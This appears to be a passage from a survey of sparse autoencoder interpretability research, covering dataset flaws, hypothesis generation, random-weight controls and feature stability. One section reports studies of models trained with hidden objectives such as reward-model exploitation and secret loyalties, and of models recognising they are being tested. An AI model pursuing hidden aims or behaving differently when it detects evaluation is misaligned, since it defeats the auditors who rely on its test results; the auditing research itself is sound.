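The most practical discoveries so far concern datasets. When Smith and colleagues prepared their data on harmful requests, they looked at the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, because all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing feature probes with linear probes.

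Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found incorrect labels in a public dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many were wrong that a single feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the labels did.

In both cases, the feature drew attention to a flaw that nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues write that with only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read through the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. If a probe for harmless prompts gives its highest scores to questions from unrelated texts, the flaw is visible. Comparing how often each token occurs in the two sets would presumably have been enough to find the question marks.

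Features may still be quicker to read, since they come with labels and a researcher can look through dozens of them at once. They also don't have to come from the model that will be trained on the data. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model's SAEs to check a dataset before training a larger model on it.

### Generating hypotheses from labelled text

Peng and colleagues' main example of discovery is a method that several of them had developed themselves. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks each received. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

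1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and train an SAE on these embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that leaves only a few features in use.
3. Ask a language model what the texts that activate each remaining feature have in common.

Each answer is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks and headlines with a question for the reader get fewer.

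The second step finds predictive features, but the result is a description in words, which may fit the feature badly. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can matter. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then:

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share of texts without the feature)

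Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature's activity. Suppose 65% of headlines where the feature is active do well, compared with 35% of the others, so S(feature) is 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept and the feature are each absent from 95% of headlines, δ is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The description must then separate the headlines by at least 0.30 − 0.105 = 0.195. If precision and recall are only 0.7, δ is about 0.316, which is larger than S(feature), so the bound guarantees no separation and the method therefore depends on accurate labels.

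The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on three real datasets: headlines with their clicks, speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews with their ratings. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the baselines, which included topic models and language models that propose hypotheses after reading examples. On synthetic data with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than theirs. It also cost less than a tenth as much as the recent methods based on language models. The SAE seems to matter, since Peng and colleagues report that selecting entries of the embedding directly gave worse hypotheses.

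This is a clear success against reasonable baselines. But the SAE is trained on embeddings of the texts in the dataset, so the discoveries are about readers and politicians, not about how a language model works.

### Can a language model find as much by reading?

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B, to analyse texts from any source. For each text, they recorded every feature's highest activation. To compare two datasets, they found the features whose frequency differed most and had a language model relabel and summarise the top 200. In the two baseline procedures, a language model read pairs of texts and proposed differences. Another language model checked how often each proposed property occurred.

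The SAE procedure found larger differences on average and used one-half to one-eighth as many tokens. For example, the researchers found that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Both procedures rely on language models to put the results into words, so the test compares an SAE plus a language model with a language model alone.

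They also searched for properties that occur together unexpectedly. They scored pairs of features by normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that are always active in the same texts. They kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". As a test, they hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The planted combinations appeared among the resulting pairs. A language model given all 1,000 texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

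The comparison somewhat favours the SAE because the language model could name at most ten correlations, while the SAE produced a list of pairs for a person to look through, and the researchers knew which ones to look for. But the method also found a real correlation in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. Mathematics problems in a particular format were correlated with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned this pattern.

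Features can also be useful without anyone interpreting them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) matched items across systems that use different notations, such as the same mathematical problem written for two proof checkers. They represented each item by its feature activations and gave rare features more weight. If a feature is active on n of N items, its weight is log(N/(1 + n)), or zero if that is negative. With 1,000 items, a feature that is active on all of them has a weight of zero, and one that is active on nine has a weight of 4.6.

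Each item scores 1 if the right match comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and these scores are averaged. For problems in the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath, Gemma-2-9B's original activation vectors scored 0.21 and the weighted features 0.66. Unweighted features scored only 0.10, and a random dictionary with the same weighting 0.15, so both the learned directions and the weighting were necessary. However, a simple comparison of the written symbols scored 0.62, and an embedding model trained for retrieval did better than the features on 8 of 15 comparisons. This task doesn't fit either half of Peng and colleagues' distinction, because nobody names a concept beforehand or needs to discover one.

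### Searching for a hidden objective

For AI safety, the most important unknown flaw would be a harmful aim that a model has learned without its developers' knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with such an aim. They trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors that this second stage had not rewarded, so it seemed to have learned to aim for whatever reward models score highly.

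Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three discovered the objective, using a mixture of SAE features, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. Features helped to connect the model's odd answers with the documents about reward models. The fourth team failed, but it could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, so its failure doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. A fair test would give all teams the same access to weights and data, but give SAEs to only some of them.

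Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use another language model to write many varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results, so part of the difficulty is using the evidence.

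Anthropic has also used features to assess models before release. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes how researchers looked for features whose activity on tests of misaligned behaviour increased during training. Several seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it behaved worse. This finding is valuable because it means that the model's good results on those tests depended partly on recognising them as tests. The work involved both sides of Peng and colleagues' distinction, since the researchers first discovered the features and then had to intervene on them to learn what they did.

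### What counts as a find

It is easier to check whether a discovery is true than whether it is valuable. One of HypotheSAEs' hypotheses is that Republicans in Congress talk more about illegal immigration, which is true but already well known. Movva and colleagues also report hypotheses that earlier detailed studies of two of the datasets had missed, but counting significant results doesn't separate new findings from known ones. A search through thousands of features will also turn up some that predict the outcome by chance, so the hypotheses need a separate test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines generating hypotheses from SAE features with formal statistical testing.

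Researchers can count the flaws a search missed only if someone planted them, and the resulting success rate depends on which flaws the researchers chose to plant. For example, a planted combination such as Croatian and emojis suits a method that looks for pairs of features. The method would miss a flaw that no feature represents, and the results would not show that it had.

A control group is also hard to arrange. Smith and colleagues already know about the question marks, so they can't test whether they would have found them without an SAE, and they only guessed afterwards that they might have missed them. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison could be biased towards the simpler method if they already knew what was wrong with the data when they tried that method, because a known flaw is easier to recognise. A better experiment would have many separate groups search the same data for the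 same amount of time, some with SAEs and some without, so that differences in skill average out.

The main alternative to SAEs, a language model that reads the texts directly, is also improving quickly. Movva and colleagues note that the language models in earlier methods could take in only a few examples at a time. Jiang and colleagues gave theirs 1,000 texts at once, but mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap model from 2025. A stronger model might find the planted correlations every time. Better language models would also help the SAE methods, which use language models to label features. The size of the SAE methods' advantage therefore has to be measured again with each generation of models.

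A language model given only another model's answers can't detect a concept that the other model represents internally but never expresses. An SAE trained on that other model's activations might reveal it. However, HypotheSAEs works on text embeddings, and Jiang and colleagues used the same Llama model to process every other model's answers, so neither could detect a concept that isn't reflected in the text. The best-controlled evidence for discovery with SAEs therefore comes from studies of texts, although auditors most need help finding what a model doesn't express.

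## What a passed or failed test shows about an interpretability method

Farrell and colleagues' clamping did worse than RMU at removing biology knowledge, while CRISP, which also relies on SAE features, did better. The failure of clamping was therefore evidence about the whole procedure, and the SAE was only one part of it.

### Five conditions for success

For features to help with a task in the way researchers intend, five things have to be true. Each can fail separately, and researchers can often check it separately:

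| Condition | A test in which it probably failed | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | No method found the carried 1 in Gemma-2-2B's additions | Look for the concept in the original activations with a supervised method |
| The SAE captures it | Probes for harmful requests transferred worse from the SAE's reconstruction than from the original vector | Train the same probe on both vectors |
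| The researcher selects the right features | In AxBench, features chosen by label detected concepts much worse than features chosen on examples | Select features in several ways |
| The intervention works | Ablating feature 9163 didn't change the answer about bats | Try several interventions on the same features |
| The task needs the concept | Removing gender features could hardly help a Gemma-2-2B classifier that already relied on profession | Remove the concept using labelled data and see whether the score changes |

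A failed test shows that at least one condition failed, but not which one. Smith and colleagues could therefore give four explanations for their feature probes' poor transfer and guess that several applied. Suppose the test succeeds only if all five conditions hold, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding. The test then succeeds 33% of the time, and a failure raises the probability that the SAE doesn't capture the concept from 20% to only about 30%.

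A test can often succeed without all five conditions being met, which makes success less informative. The refusal clamp suppressed biology answers with a direction unrelated to biology, and a list of gendered words solved the Bias in Bios task. Suppose a test still succeeds a quarter of the time when at least one condition fails. A success then raises the probability that the SAE captures the concept from 80% to 90%, rather than to 100%.

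### Useful features or a useful procedure

To find out how a procedure succeeded, researchers can replace one part and keep the rest. If random directions work as well as the features' own, as they did in one of Farrell and colleagues' two models, the direction's meaning doesn't explain the result. If supervised directions work as well, the direction may matter, but researchers could have found a working one without an SAE. BLOCK-EM, which penalises 20 features during fine-tuning, passed the first control but wasn't tested against the second.

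Each version also needs the same amount of tuning. If researchers try 200 settings for one method and only one setting for its rival, the first method will often win by luck, even if the two are equally good. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning CRISP and its rivals equally.

Two further controls replace the language model or the dictionary. Researchers have mostly applied them to label quality and benchmark scores.

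### Features from models that never learned anything

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with four alternatives:

- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix
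- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that its activations carry no consistent information about the text

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then judged whether marked tokens fit a description, which is called the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped across layers, and only the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random and trained models similarly well.

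This is probably because a random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "dog", and the label "the word dog" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many rare items, such as words, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this structure.

The trained models did have different features from the random ones, but the label scores didn't reflect this. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

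The overlap in label scores also has limits. In the smallest models, random weights led to noticeably lower scores, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Karvonen and others found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from models with random weights. The overlap therefore shows that a high average label score is weak evidence of learned computation, especially in larger language models, but not that the features of trained models are artefacts.

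*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends that interpretability researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

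### Random dictionaries

An SAE with tens of thousands of features offers many chances for a similar error, because some features will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues measured this by restricting parts of the SAE to random values. These are their results for a BatchTopK SAE in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Variance captured | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Editing facts |
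|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper mainly claims that its restricted SAEs match trained ones, but it picks the best restricted SAE separately for each score. The 0.69 for probing comes from random directions, and the 0.73 for editing comes from directions kept close to their initial values. No restricted SAE matches the trained one on every score. Across three model-layer combinations and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

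Trivial strategies get about 0.5 on RAVEL's editing score, so random directions, at 0.55, hardly work. At a later layer of the same model, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so we can learn little from the small gaps there about whether training matters.

Directions kept near a random start do well at editing, but they are far from random. They need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point r, which allows:

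v = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r. If training sets u to a concept's direction, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any feature's random starting point. But a trained feature with a similarity of 0.6 to the concept could be enough for many edits.

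Probing is more worrying because random directions score almost as well as the trained SAE. The gap is only 0.03 with a single feature and 0.05 with five, where guessing would score 0.50. A good single-feature probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

### Similar scores from different features

Even if a trained dictionary clearly beats random ones, another training run may produce a different dictionary that is equally good. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only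 30% of features were shared.

Unshared features can still have good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest available partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, however, labels scored higher for features that appeared in more runs.

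In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, and the average feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The two percentages are not directly comparable because their SAEs were smaller, and they compared only directions and didn't require one-to-one pairs.

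Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable features were also more often about surface details such as fragments of words.

As a group, though, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in different runs, so they were not just noise. Suppose a model represents something in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every vector in the plane, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the other. It would be wrong to call any of the six directions the model's own unit, although the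 plane could be one.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, connect this problem to downstream scores. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to count shared features. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training data | Shared with reference, ReLU | Shared with reference, BatchTopK |
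|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Many of the SAEBench scores were much closer than this. For a ReLU SAE with 16,384 features, label quality was 0.703 with 5 million vectors and 0.712 with 500 million, and the RAVEL scores were 0.657 and 0.641. Single-feature probing differed more, at 0.756 and 0.805. The unlearning score varied most across budgets and designs. The ReLU SAE had well over a thousand features active at a time, so it was hardly sparse, but the researchers found broadly similar patterns for other designs.

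Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the random start, and they don't report how many features two SAEs trained on the full data would share. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from using less data. In two of their three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, independent runs might agree even less.

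These results limit what a downstream score can show. The score measures a dictionary together with a way of selecting and using its features. If two dictionaries get similar scores with mostly different features, the score can't establish that either contains the model's own units. This matters a great deal to someone who claims to have discovered that the model has a feature for deception, though it need not matter to someone who wants to remove knowledge from a model.

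### Useful, accurately labelled, or used by the model

People who call a feature "real" or "meaningful" may be making any of three claims, none of which implies another. They may mean that the feature is useful, which is to say that it helps with a task more than the available alternatives. They may mean that its label accurately describes when it is active or what it does. Or they may mean that the model computes with it, so that its normal values affect later layers and the output.

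A feature can be useful even if its label is wrong, like the "flower" feature that CRISP suppressed to remove biology knowledge. A feature can also be useful even if the model doesn't compute with it. For example, HypotheSAEs uses features of text embeddings to predict which headlines attract clicks, and the predictions work whether or not the embedding model uses those features.

An accurate label doesn't make a feature useful. A feature for the word "she" is easy to label, but deleting the word from the biographies has the same effect as removing the feature. Heap and colleagues also found many accurately labelled features in random models, which had learned no computation.

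A model can rely on features that nobody has a practical use for. Pythia-70M, for example, uses such features for subject-verb agreement. A model may also rely on features that are easy to mislabel, such as the copying features in Gemma-2-2B, which promote different words in different prompts.

The three claims therefore need different evidence. Showing that features are useful requires comparing them with rival methods. Checking a label requires texts other than the ones that produced it, including texts on which the feature is weakly active or unexpectedly inactive. To show that the model computes with a feature, researchers have to change its activation within the normal range and compare the effect with that of changing other features.

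### Should tasks be the main measure of progress?

Marks welcomes the field's growing focus on downstream tasks. He argues for testing early because, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already be useful. He treats SAEs as a way of clustering activations that is loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and he never expected them to give a complete and exact account.

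He also argues that a strong baseline can show that the SAE's success was less impressive than it seemed, or that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. If a linear probe finds the same flaw in a dataset as an SAE, he mostly draws the first conclusion, because reading what the probe responds to is itself a kind of interpretability. If searching the training data by meaning works as well as SAEs for finding a hidden objective, he draws the second.

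Marks thinks the best tasks are those where no data separates what one wants to detect from something similar. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its evaluator believes, and the two may be the same for every question whose answer people know. A commenter doubted that this would be a problem in practice, since researchers could put the effort they now spend on interpretability into creating better data. The SHIFT experiment can't settle this, because better data was easy to create there.

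Google DeepMind's interpretability team made tasks central to its work in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. Their proposal also covers work outside mechanistic interpretability. Their motivating example is Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better in that case than more complex methods.

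Researchers who aim for full understanding can reply that its benefits may come late. Someone who wants to rule out a hidden aim in a model has to explain nearly everything the model does, because the aim could be in the unexplained part. Researchers whose approach will eventually succeed may therefore do no better at this task after explaining half of a model than they did at the start. Early tests would then favour methods that work sooner, such as prompting and probes, which may stop working as models change.

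This reply needs another measure of progress, since otherwise no result could count against the programme. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, who developed SAEs at OpenAI, agreed in the same discussion that this expressed the damage better than the usual percentage. He proposed judging SAEs by this measure and by whether people can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each feature is active.

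The usual percentage compares the SAE with replacing the activations with zeros, which damages the model so much that almost anything scores well by comparison. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.1 with the SAE, the SAE "recovers" 99% of the loss added by the zeros. Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs recovered 99.3% with 5 million vectors and 99.5% with 500 million. Despite the similar scores, the first SAE does about 40% more damage, because it leaves 0.7% unrecovered rather than 0.5%.

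Gao's second criterion is also stricter than the label-scoring tests that random models can pass. The label "mentions of living rooms" would fail it, because the feature is inactive on mentions in French. A dictionary that met both criteria might still not be the one the model uses, since several dictionaries might meet them.

The failures of SAEs also don't show that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers should return to studying neurons directly. Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed hopelessly mixed, which helped persuade the field that networks store concepts in superposition. Cammarata attributes this apparent mixing to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements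 to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers were mistaken to train a second network, the SAE, to untangle the first.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

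Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models misbehaved in real incidents. It also worries that people will learn less from reading a model's written reasoning, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without it than earlier Claude models could. These reasons would justify a change of priorities even if full understanding were achievable in the long run. They also support part of the argument for looking inside models, because methods that read only text may become less reliable.

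A newer tool translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

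The benchmark result is good evidence that the descriptions help an investigator, but it doesn't show that each one is accurate. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.
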